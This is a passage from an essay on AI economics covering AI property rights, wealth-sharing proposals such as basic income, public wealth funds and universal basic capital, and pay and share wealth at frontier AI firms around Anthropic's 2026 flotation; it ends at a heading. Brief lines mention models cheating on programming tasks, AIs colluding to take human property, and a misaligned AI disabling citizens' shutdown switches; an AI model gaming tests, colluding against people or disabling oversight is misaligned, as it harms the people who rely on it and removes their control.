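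Other commenters objected that today's models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not fully absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that he was describing a kind of alignment that might eventually succeed, not claiming that it had. Another reader pointed out that in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, a small committee ends up controlling the AIs and shareholders hardly seem to matter. Alexander replied that wealth survives in that scenario and some people become trillionaires, but even the richest have less power than the few people who control the AIs.

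### Why AIs and governments might respect property

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* begins with a simple calculation in which taking someone's property looks worthwhile if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of what the owner would have produced with it. As AI improves, what people produce themselves matters less, so theft becomes more tempting. Anyone who argues that property rights will hold therefore has to show that stealing would remain expensive.

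Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that property rights could protect humans if AIs had them too. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states do not confiscate Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, when they could amend the Constitution to make it legal and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everybody else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing, as happened in Russia after the Bolshevik seizures. In his view, AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, so he wants to give AIs with lasting goals the right to earn wages and own assets.

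Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, challenged this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He argued that Alaskans are much like other Americans, but humans who produced nothing would be very different from AIs that did all the work, so the AIs could agree to rob only the useless and still feel safe themselves. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete. Suppose weak, middling and strong AIs all do different jobs. The weak ones can expect better models to replace them eventually, leaving them as useless as humans but still with savings. They would therefore oppose any rule that let others rob the useless.

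Filan pointed out that this assumes AI will keep improving. Assadi considered the objection that engineers might keep upgrading old AIs so they never became obsolete, and asked why people could not upgrade humans too. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily than a brain.

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of Assadi's case in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care more about whether the locals respect property than about whether the locals share their values. Hanson argues that if robots dealt with humans under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings, though no longer at the centre of events. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that even modest savings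 could support many descendants if property remained secure, which is a reason to save something but not to spend one's twenties trying to get as rich as possible.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as people who respect one another's property take eggs from hens without considering it theft. AIs might make deals by inspecting one another's minds for honesty, or by jointly building another AI that they all trusted. Humans could not take part because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. The supplement also argues that if a city's laws gave most of the property to mice and required humans to obey the mice's decisions, nobody would expect the mice to stay in charge for long.

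Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate so well. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Large differences in sophistication do not usually lead to robbery either. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet he is safe from it. But both are subject to the same courts, and the man still provides something people want. His situation is a better comparison for a period in which humans and AIs work together than for a world in which humans have nothing to offer, for which the hen is the better comparison.

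Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need no partners, or if AIs can coordinate perfectly. In early 2026 Assadi put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10%. In such an explosion, AI would rapidly improve its own software, which could make one AI that powerful. The speed of change also matters to the historical argument. Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that may have benefited those who carried it out is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where two very unequal societies met suddenly and shared no legal system. Conquerors elsewhere usually took less. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule.

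Even if Assadi is right, investors in AI companies might be disappointed. AIs with property rights would own their wages, and humans could no longer own the AIs. A company that had spent billions training a model would have to hope that the model chose to repay it. Assadi sees this as a benefit, because it would give companies a commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to repay them. But shareholders would give up much of the income that had made AI shares attractive in exchange for making their property safer.

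The argument also does little to rule out the seizure that Borretti describes. His AIs are obedient and own nothing, so they have no savings to protect. Any fear of being next would have to come from people, such as generals and politicians with investments of their own, or foreigners deciding whether to lend the government money. That fear could be quite an effective deterrent in peacetime, when a government could raise plenty of money by taxing companies while leaving their owners in place. It would deter a government much less during a war for national survival, when Borretti expects the seizure.

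### What a share can insure against

Borretti asks whether wealth can last forever, but most people who buy shares have more immediate concerns. Years or decades could pass between the first mass layoffs and any of these endings. Meanwhile, courts would still enforce contracts and landlords would still want rent, so people with savings would be better off than people without. Kulveit and colleagues accept that humans might benefit from owning capital even as their influence declined. The claim that capital will protect no one is therefore too strong, unless the change comes very quickly.

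Astral Codex Ten's essay on moon ownership describes futures in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty. Only in those futures would it matter much who had become rich in time. Assadi and Hanson give reasons to think such futures may be more likely than the essay suggests, and a slow transition would make them more likely still.

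Shares are poor insurance against the worst outcomes of AGI, because their value depends on AI staying under human control, courts that still work and a government that leaves owners alone. Buying more shares secures none of these. Someone with $20 million would get through a long period of unemployment more comfortably than someone with $200,000, but would be no safer from a misaligned AI, and a government looking for assets to seize would probably target the larger fortune first.

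## The case for spreading ownership instead of racing for it

Individuals can buy shares to prepare for losing their wages, but many people cannot afford to. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no stock in 2022. Better investment advice would not help them much. People who favour shared ownership want governments or companies to give everyone a stake in the machines, so that a comfortable life after AGI does not depend on having bought shares early.

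Proposals for sharing wealth after AGI differ mainly in how much control over capital they give citizens, as Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). Philanthropy gives them none. A basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. Public wealth funds give them more, and universal basic capital, which gives every citizen income-producing assets and not only cash, gives them more still. Citizens would have the most control if each could physically switch off some of the machines. Control matters because people who can no longer strike would have little else to bargain with if the payments stopped.

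### Gifts and promises

Philanthropy requires no new law, and some of the likely winners have already promised large donations. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. OpenAI's non-profit foundation holds more than $200 billion, most of it unspent. But donors decide who benefits and when, and much of this money may go to medical research or AI safety instead of to people who have lost their jobs.

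Trammell and Ho describe how giving could become dependable. If the owners of robots all needed one another's cooperation, and each cooperated only with owners who made a yearly gift to everyone else, an owner who stopped giving would lose business. The custom would still depend on the owners, who could agree among themselves to drop it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who recommends relying on it.

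A contract could hold a company to its promise more firmly. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would bind itself in advance to give away a large part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, so signing would cost almost nothing today. But a company that reached the threshold would be rich enough to fight the contract in court for years.

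The clause remains a proposal, and a company can later change such a promise, as OpenAI did. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received ordinary shares instead.

### Cash from the state

Under a universal basic income, the government taxes companies or their owners and pays everybody the same amount in cash. Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton support the idea. Amodei said in June 2026 that it might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). People could spend the money as they liked, including on shares. They could also ruin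 themselves by borrowing against future payments, so some versions would forbid such loans, as American law does for Social Security pensions.

Even if democracies kept paying a basic income to people who no longer worked, it could fall far behind average income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a fixed sum soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. If average income grew by 10% a year, a fixed payment that began at half the average would be worth about 7% of it after twenty years. Legislators could tie the payment to total capital income, but owners of capital would have good reason to lobby for slower increases.

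### Public wealth funds

With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the shares and uses the returns for its citizens. Trammell and Ho see two advantages over a basic income. The state can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad.

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The 2025 dividend was only $1,000, because legislators now spend most of what they draw from the fund on public services. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the state could decide the dividend annually, like any other spending.

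Norway's fund is much larger, at roughly $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, but it pays no individual dividend. The government spends part of the returns on public services instead. Trammell and Ho consider this closer to "universal basic services", in which the state would provide everything people need, including food and housing.

American politicians and AI companies proposed several similar funds in 2026. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes one that OpenAI suggested in April, which would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's own *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called its ideas "early and exploratory". By July the company had discussed a more definite plan with the Trump administration, in which every leading American AI developer would put 5% of its shares into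 a fund modelled on Alaska's. The Decoder reported that the talks were still "conceptual" and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of it.

A government that owns part of an AI company also has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government stake in OpenAI would give officials an interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models. News of the possible stake came only days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026).

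Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger stake. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the biggest AI companies, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. At June's valuations, the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and a 5% dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000 a year.

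The dividend may be hard to pay at first. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest what they earn, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the yearly payments would still shrink with the fund.

The bill did not yet have a number when Mollenkamp (2026) covered it in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. But in a survey that Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69% supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. That support might weaken once companies campaign against a particular law.

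Critics who spoke to The Center Square predicted that the tax would drive AI companies offshore. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are unlike the industries that normally pay for such funds. This is a fair objection to the comparison with Alaska and Norway. Oil deposits can't move, and the state often owns them from the start, whereas an AI company depends on engineers, software and chips, which can all move.

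Public ownership also does little to prevent the seizure that Borretti describes, since the commission would answer to whoever controlled the presidency and the Senate. But Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund voting as one large shareholder might influence companies more than millions of citizens with a few shares each would.

### Shares in each citizen's name

Under universal basic capital, citizens rather than the state own shares, vote them and receive the dividends. Altman proposed a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their value, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would get an equal part of the proceeds. Over ten years, more than a fifth of each company would pass to the public, compared with the one-time 5% in OpenAI's recent plan. Axios' *AI billionaires brace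 for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Altman had come to favour "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment.

The United States already has a very small scheme of this kind. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born between 2025 and 2028, but today's anxious graduates get nothing. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, a child will have about $2,400 at 18.

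Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening such accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies, since they can now hold only index funds. It recommends this when unemployment is about 5%. At around 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits. The government would turn to basic income, wealth funds or other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic has also committed $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship programme.

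Waiting for mass unemployment before spreading ownership seems a mistake. AI shares might be very expensive by then, and workers would have lost much of their bargaining power. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues summarise, regard early distribution as insurance. Nobody knows how much AI companies will be worth, so giving everyone shares now protects people if the companies become very valuable.

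Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for a government to give people shares directly instead of cash to buy their own. Some people would save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always go back to work. Widespread ownership also protects everyone from a few people who might use their wealth to dominate politics, and no individual has much reason to pay for that protection. Finally, small investors often cannot buy into private companies, but a large pooled fund can.

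These benefits disappear if people sell. Growiec and colleagues conclude that citizens must not be able to transfer their shares or accumulate other people's. Otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated, as happened when Russians sold their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. But under such a rule, people could not sell their shares to pay for an emergency operation, and politicians would be under pressure to allow exceptions.

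In the most extreme design, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device for directing it, shutting it down or even destroying it. If the government stopped protecting people's incomes, citizens could halt part of the economy, much as strikers do now. Trammell and Patel's reasoning is that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production.

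Trammell and Ho concede that the switch may sound cartoonish and use it mainly to show how far control could go. It has severe practical problems. Criminals could threaten owners, hackers could black out a city, and a government with robot police could confiscate switches as easily as shares. A misaligned AI would also have strong reason to disable the switches first.

### What a stake would pay

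Suppose an AI company worth $1.2 trillion gives 5% of its shares to the public. The stake is worth $60 billion, or about $176 for each of 340 million Americans. At a 5% annual return, each person's share would yield about $9 a year. Even if the company became a hundred times more valuable, the payment would be only about $880 a year.

Paying people enough to live on would take far more capital. Giving 340 million people $20,000 each would cost $6.8 trillion a year. At a 5% return, that requires about $136 trillion, or $400,000 per person. Sanders's fund would have about a twentieth of that. Norway comes close, with more than $350,000 per person, but it has invested oil money for thirty years and has a smaller population than New York City.

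A public fund would need less capital if returns rose. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, and at a 20% return, $34 trillion would be enough. Company values would probably grow too. The fund would therefore do little for someone who lost a job in the next few years, but it could become very valuable if the economy were fully automated, as people who fear a permanent underclass expect.

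### Taxing machines that can move

Governments could leave the shares where they are and tax the income instead. Growiec and colleagues compare the two approaches with a simple formula:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Output requires physical capital (including robots and computer chips) and instructions for operating it. The instructions come from human thinking, AI software, or both. Once software can supply all the instructions, the economy no longer needs human thinking. Software is easy to copy onto whatever hardware is available, so hardware becomes the scarce input, and its owners end up with nearly all the income.

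This counts against a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge for their models. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's economic framework lists such a tax among its options. Suppose hardware and software each earn half of all income at first. In one version of the formula, if hardware then doubles while software grows twentyfold, software's share falls to about 9%. A token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the early years, because so few people own AI software, but there would eventually be little software income left to tax.

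A capital tax that pays for a basic income would keep working. If the government raised the payment in line with capital income, after-tax incomes could be much the same as under universal basic capital. But existing owners would keep their capital, and they would have more reason to hide assets or lobby for lower taxes. Growiec and colleagues therefore slightly favour universal basic capital, the only policy they examine that directly changes ownership.

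The ranking assumes that AI stays under human control and that software becomes cheap relative to hardware. The second assumption could fail if one company had a model that nobody else could match. That company could keep charging high prices, and a token tax would remain useful for longer than the formula implies.

Trammell and Patel argue for a high, progressive tax on capital because full automation would remove a natural check on inequality. While production needs workers, each additional machine is less useful than the last, since there are only so many people to operate them. As the rich build more machines, returns on capital fall and wages rise. Robots that need no operators would stay useful no matter how many the rich built.

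People who saved more, or earned higher returns in private markets, would then keep getting richer relative to everyone else indefinitely. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest on record for a country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. After full automation, the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate.

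Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does now, because an economy that runs on machines grows by reinvesting what they earn. Suppose that machines return 20% a year and their owners reinvest three quarters of that, so the economy grows by 15%. If the government takes a quarter of the owners' income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth drops to about 11%. After twenty years, the economy is 8 times its original size instead of 16. That is a large loss, but people without capital would still be better off, since they would get a quarter of the economy's income instead of none.

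A bigger difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the existing machines where they are and put all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, it would take nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it would take less than a year.

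Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce either, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Today, other countries can pressure a tax haven because its economy is small. If a haven attracted most of the world's robots, it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a capital tax would need strong international coordination, which they expect to become harder. Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on them could raise no more than that. They find inheritance taxes more promising because about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend before they died, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing them while they are alive.

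Capital can move abroad, which is a strong argument for owning shares instead of taxing profits, since a shareholder gets dividends wherever the factory is. But the public has to acquire the shares first, and founders who expected a levy could start their next company in another country. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

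Sales could also give other countries a claim. American plans mostly leave foreigners out, although AI may cost them their jobs too. If the $60 billion stake belonged to everyone in the world, each person would own about $7 of it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because imported machines make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation. Growiec and colleagues add that if AI profits flow out of a poorer country, incomes there could become more equal while the country as a whole becomes poorer. A scheme that protected every American could therefore still leave some countries as a permanent underclass.

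### Whether sharing would calm the race

There is no direct evidence on whether a shared stake would make people race less, and the answer probably depends on why they are racing. An accountant who saves hard for fear of poverty could relax if they expected a reliable income. The well-paid workers Das described would be harder to calm, because a dividend of $1,000 a year would mean little to them, and so would a livable income if their goal is to keep up with their friends.

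Large levies could also weaken the race by reducing what people stand to gain from it. An engineer who holds $20 million in AI shares would keep about $10 million under Sanders's tax, which is still a good reason to join the company, and $19 million under OpenAI's plan.

Even a generous plan for sharing ownership has to be credible to people who think they have two or three years left to secure a position. A 25-year-old cannot plan around talks at a conceptual stage or a bill without a number, and Alaska's experience suggests that a dividend is not safe even after decades. Shares in the young person's own name would be more convincing, because a later government would have to take them away openly. Congress could start with small amounts and add to them every year. If young people then took fewer jobs they disliked just to get equity, or put less of their savings into long-shot bets, that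 would suggest they had wanted security.

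## What jobs and shares at leading AI firms have paid

A public dividend of $1,000 a year is small compared with what some AI employees already own. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its average employee held an estimated $44 million in stock. People who race to join a frontier AI firm can cite that figure as proof that the plan works, though it worked best for the few hundred people who joined by 2024, when it was far from clear which company to choose.

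### Meta's offers and the $100 million dispute

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and even more in yearly pay. Meta had fallen behind in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new superintelligence team. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in senior roles had received offers on that scale, and that the money was a mixture of things, not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI together for Meta, publicly denied that the three had received $100 million for signing.

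Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman could make Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal, while Bosworth was talking to thousands of employees who might want the same money. Later reporting suggests that nine-figure packages existed but were rare. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. Such a package is worth much less than a signing bonus of the same size, because the recipient has to stay for years to collect it all and most of it depends on the share price.

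The best-known offer of that summer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's package could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, but only with top bonuses and exceptional share performance. Meta disputed this description. Tulloch turned the offer down and joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, so there is no evidence that they ever agreed on $1.5 billion.

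Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September that he had put off his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. The Journal had described the original offer as covering at least six years. On those terms, if the pay had built up evenly, he would have left with at most about a sixth of it.

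OpenAI's figures give a better idea of what less famous employees received. In December 2025 the Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 people. After adjusting for inflation, that was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI's figure is the value of one year's awards at the time, whereas Anthropic's $44 million covers everything its staff had been awarded and still held after the share price had soared, so the two aren't directly comparable.

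### Why one researcher can be worth so much

Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Meituan, thinks a salary of 100 million yuan (about $14 million) is cheap for a top AI researcher. According to 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人* (2026), he reasons that companies spend tens of billions of yuan training models, and that a more efficient team can decide whether a model succeeds. The salary would be well under 1% of that spending.

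Companies often have to commit to a training run before they know whether its design will work. If a run costs $2 billion and a researcher's advice raises its chance of success from 80% to 85%, that advice saves the company an average of $100 million. The same advice is worth more when the budget is bigger. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Someone who found a way to use that computing power 1% more efficiently would save the company about $9 billion.

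An employer only has to pay a researcher enough to beat the next-best offer, which may be less than the researcher is worth to it. If a researcher is worth $300 million to Meta and $200 million to OpenAI, Meta can hire them for a little over $200 million. OpenAI's limit depends on how much it would lose if the researcher left, including any advantage Meta would gain from what the researcher knows. Closely matched companies therefore bid more. If OpenAI stopped bidding and the next-best offer was $20 million, the researcher's price would fall to about $20 million, even though they were as skilled as before.

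This explains high pay for people whose judgement affects an entire model. Recruiters and office managers at Anthropic are also millionaires, but that is because the company paid them partly in shares while it was small.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, along with 1.1 billion other stock awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. At that price, the options were worth about $80 each, or about $144 billion in total, and the other awards were worth about $91 billion.

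That comes to about $235 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives a total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives $240 billion because it leaves out the roughly $5 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It also assumes 5,400 employees, so its average is almost the same.

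Reports of the whole company's value differ much more. On 19 November, the first day of trading, journalists valued it at anything from $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion. The share price moved a lot that day, but they also used two different share counts. The lower count was about 13 billion, and the "fully diluted" count was about 18 billion, which includes shares that staff and others can still claim through options and similar awards. The table applies both counts to each price.

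| Time in November 2026 | Share price | Value at about 13 billion shares | Value at about 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.08 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| 20 November | about $90 | $1.18 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
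| 23 November | about $88 | $1.15 trillion | $1.59 trillion |

Anthropic's share price fell about 13% from the opening to the close. Cameron's account implies a loss of more than a third, from briefly over $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion, because the two valuations use different share counts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) values the company at nearly $1.8 trillion, which matches the closing price on the larger count.

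Reports also differ on how much was raised. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the offering expanded to about $93.5 billion, which is what selling 15% more shares at the same price would raise.

The value of an employee's shares depended enormously on when they joined. In *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Andrew Benson's estimates of what each year's recruits would hold if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. The table below also scales these estimates down to the offer price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

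| Joined | Number of people | Benson, at $2 trillion | Benson, scaled to $83 a share | The Jerusalem Post, at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023 | 300 to 500 | $110m to $400m | $83m to $300m | at least $100m |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200m to $300m | $150m to $225m | $100m to $150m |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70m to $95m | $53m to $71m | $10m to $35m |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10m to $20m | $8m to $15m | $10m to $35m |

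The two sets of estimates differ most for people who joined in 2025, partly because The Jerusalem Post groups them with the 2026 recruits. Both are models based on guesses about how Anthropic divided the shares, because the company published totals for its staff but not individual holdings.

Estimates of how many employees hold at least $100 million vary for the same reason. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) cites a count of 598, excluding founders, by the investment firm Hill. CNBC reported at least 400, and *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a figure of around 400. Benson's table implies about 940, but it uses a share price a third higher than the offer price.

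The average of $44 million is a misleading guide to what a typical employee has, because the few hundred largest holdings raise it. Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees, just over half the workforce, held more than $10 million, so the median holding may be only a little above $10 million. The average may also be too high because former employees probably hold some of the options, or too low because it leaves out shares that staff already owned outright.

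Some headlines made the staff's gains look larger by including the founders' gains. Fore's second article puts the combined wealth of employees and founders at $433 billion at the first day's closing price, but each of the seven founders had more than $20 billion of that. Fore says the total had dropped to around $350 billion when the shares were at about $88. A drop proportional to the share price would have left about $390 billion.

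### Turning shares into money

Employees usually earn their share awards gradually, often over four years, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. This gives employees a strong reason to stay, and much of what a new recruit could gain depends on continuing to work there as well as on the future share price.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and will allow another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes further release dates for restricted shares. The Jerusalem Post estimates that people who joined in the past two years could raise $500,000 to $1.5 million on the first day. That is less than 10% of their estimated holdings, which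 suggests that the limit applies only to vested stock. If so, an engineer with $20 million in awards, a quarter of them vested, could have sold $500,000 worth before tax.

The next release of staff shares could push the price down. If all the staff's awards had vested, the 35% released would be about a billion shares, close to the number that the company and its investors sold in the flotation. The actual number will be smaller, but many employees will have reason to sell at the same time, since their salaries and most of their savings depend on one company.

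Founders and early investors have found it easier to cash out. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's co-founders received nearly $2 billion from the flotation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before going public, stated that existing shareholders would sell shares alongside the company.

Staff at private companies have to wait for their employer to arrange a share sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. By June 2026 its valuation had reached $852 billion (Bowers, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*), so anyone who sold in October missed a large gain. Smith lists other AI start-ups with high valuations, including Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. Unless those companies arrange sales or go public, their employees cannot easily turn their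 shares into money for a house or other investments.

Anthropic's share price fell by about 9% between the close on 19 November and 23 November. Smith bought shares on the first day, and they lost value the next. A bigger fall is possible, because the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing costs. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation assumes Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". But Smith thinks the company could become as valuable as Google or Microsoft.

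Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks applicants what they would do if its stock fell to zero, partly because Dario Amodei worries that people are joining for the money.

### Joining late, or joining the wrong firm

An employee whose options had the average price of $2.91 saw the shares rise about 28-fold by the flotation. Someone who joins now and receives shares at $88 would do as well only if Anthropic were worth about $45 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Shares awarded to people who joined in the summer of 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, had risen by only about 55% at the offer price. New recruits can still become rich if the company gives them enough stock, but they can no longer expect a small award to be enough.

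Early employees also had to pick the right company. In mid-2023 investors valued the start-ups Anthropic and Inflection AI at about $4 billion each. Inflection had well-known founders and had just raised $1.3 billion. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. The staff still had good jobs, but their Inflection shares did not make them as rich as their counterparts at Anthropic. An engineer with offers from both companies in 2023 would have had little basis for predicting this.

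Some start-ups fail completely. Builder.ai, a British company that promised to make apps easy to build, was once worth more than $1 billion but began insolvency proceedings in 2025. Shareholders are paid last when a company goes bust, so employees who accepted lower salaries in return for stock usually get nothing for their shares.

Staff can be left out of a deal even when their start-up is in demand. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees were not part of the deal. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and agreed to give all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds.

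Few people get the chance to make this bet. Anthropic's 5,300 employees are about one in 32,000 American workers, and the 598 people in Hill's estimate are fewer than one in 280,000. Competition for the remaining jobs is intense. Smith says almost every smart person he knows in Silicon Valley works at Anthropic or has seriously considered working there.

The leading firms are still hiring. Benson estimates that more than half of Anthropic's employees joined in 2026. But Wei describes a sharp reversal in China. During the rush to build models in 2023 and 2024, companies there paid people with new doctorates and no work experience 3 to 4 million yuan a year, or roughly $400,000 to $550,000. In 2025 a handful of top researchers received packages of around 100 million yuan. By 2026 only a few companies were still building large models, and some graduates with papers at leading conferences and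 internships at top AI firms could not get an interview.

This fits the bidding explanation, since pay should fall when companies stop bidding, however talented the candidates are. Wei expects no more than seven or eight Chinese model developers to remain next year, and thinks there are already too many people even among the top 100 in the field. Many of the rest, he says, only implement details of other people's designs. Wei is one recruiter describing China, so his account doesn't show that American graduates face the same problem. He advises people who can't find work building models to move into AI applications, which he predicts will take off in 2027. He is now an AI entrepreneur, so he may benefit if they take his advice.

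## Funds and personal savings plans built on early AGI

People who cannot get a job at a frontier AI firm can try to buy a share of the gains from AI. The best-known attempt is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024 and named after his essay. Hedge funds manage money for institutions and rich people, and can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The fund multiplied its first investors' money more than tenfold, then lost two thirds of its value in a month, even though much of what Aschenbrenner had forecast about AI was coming true.

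### Aschenbrenner's fund

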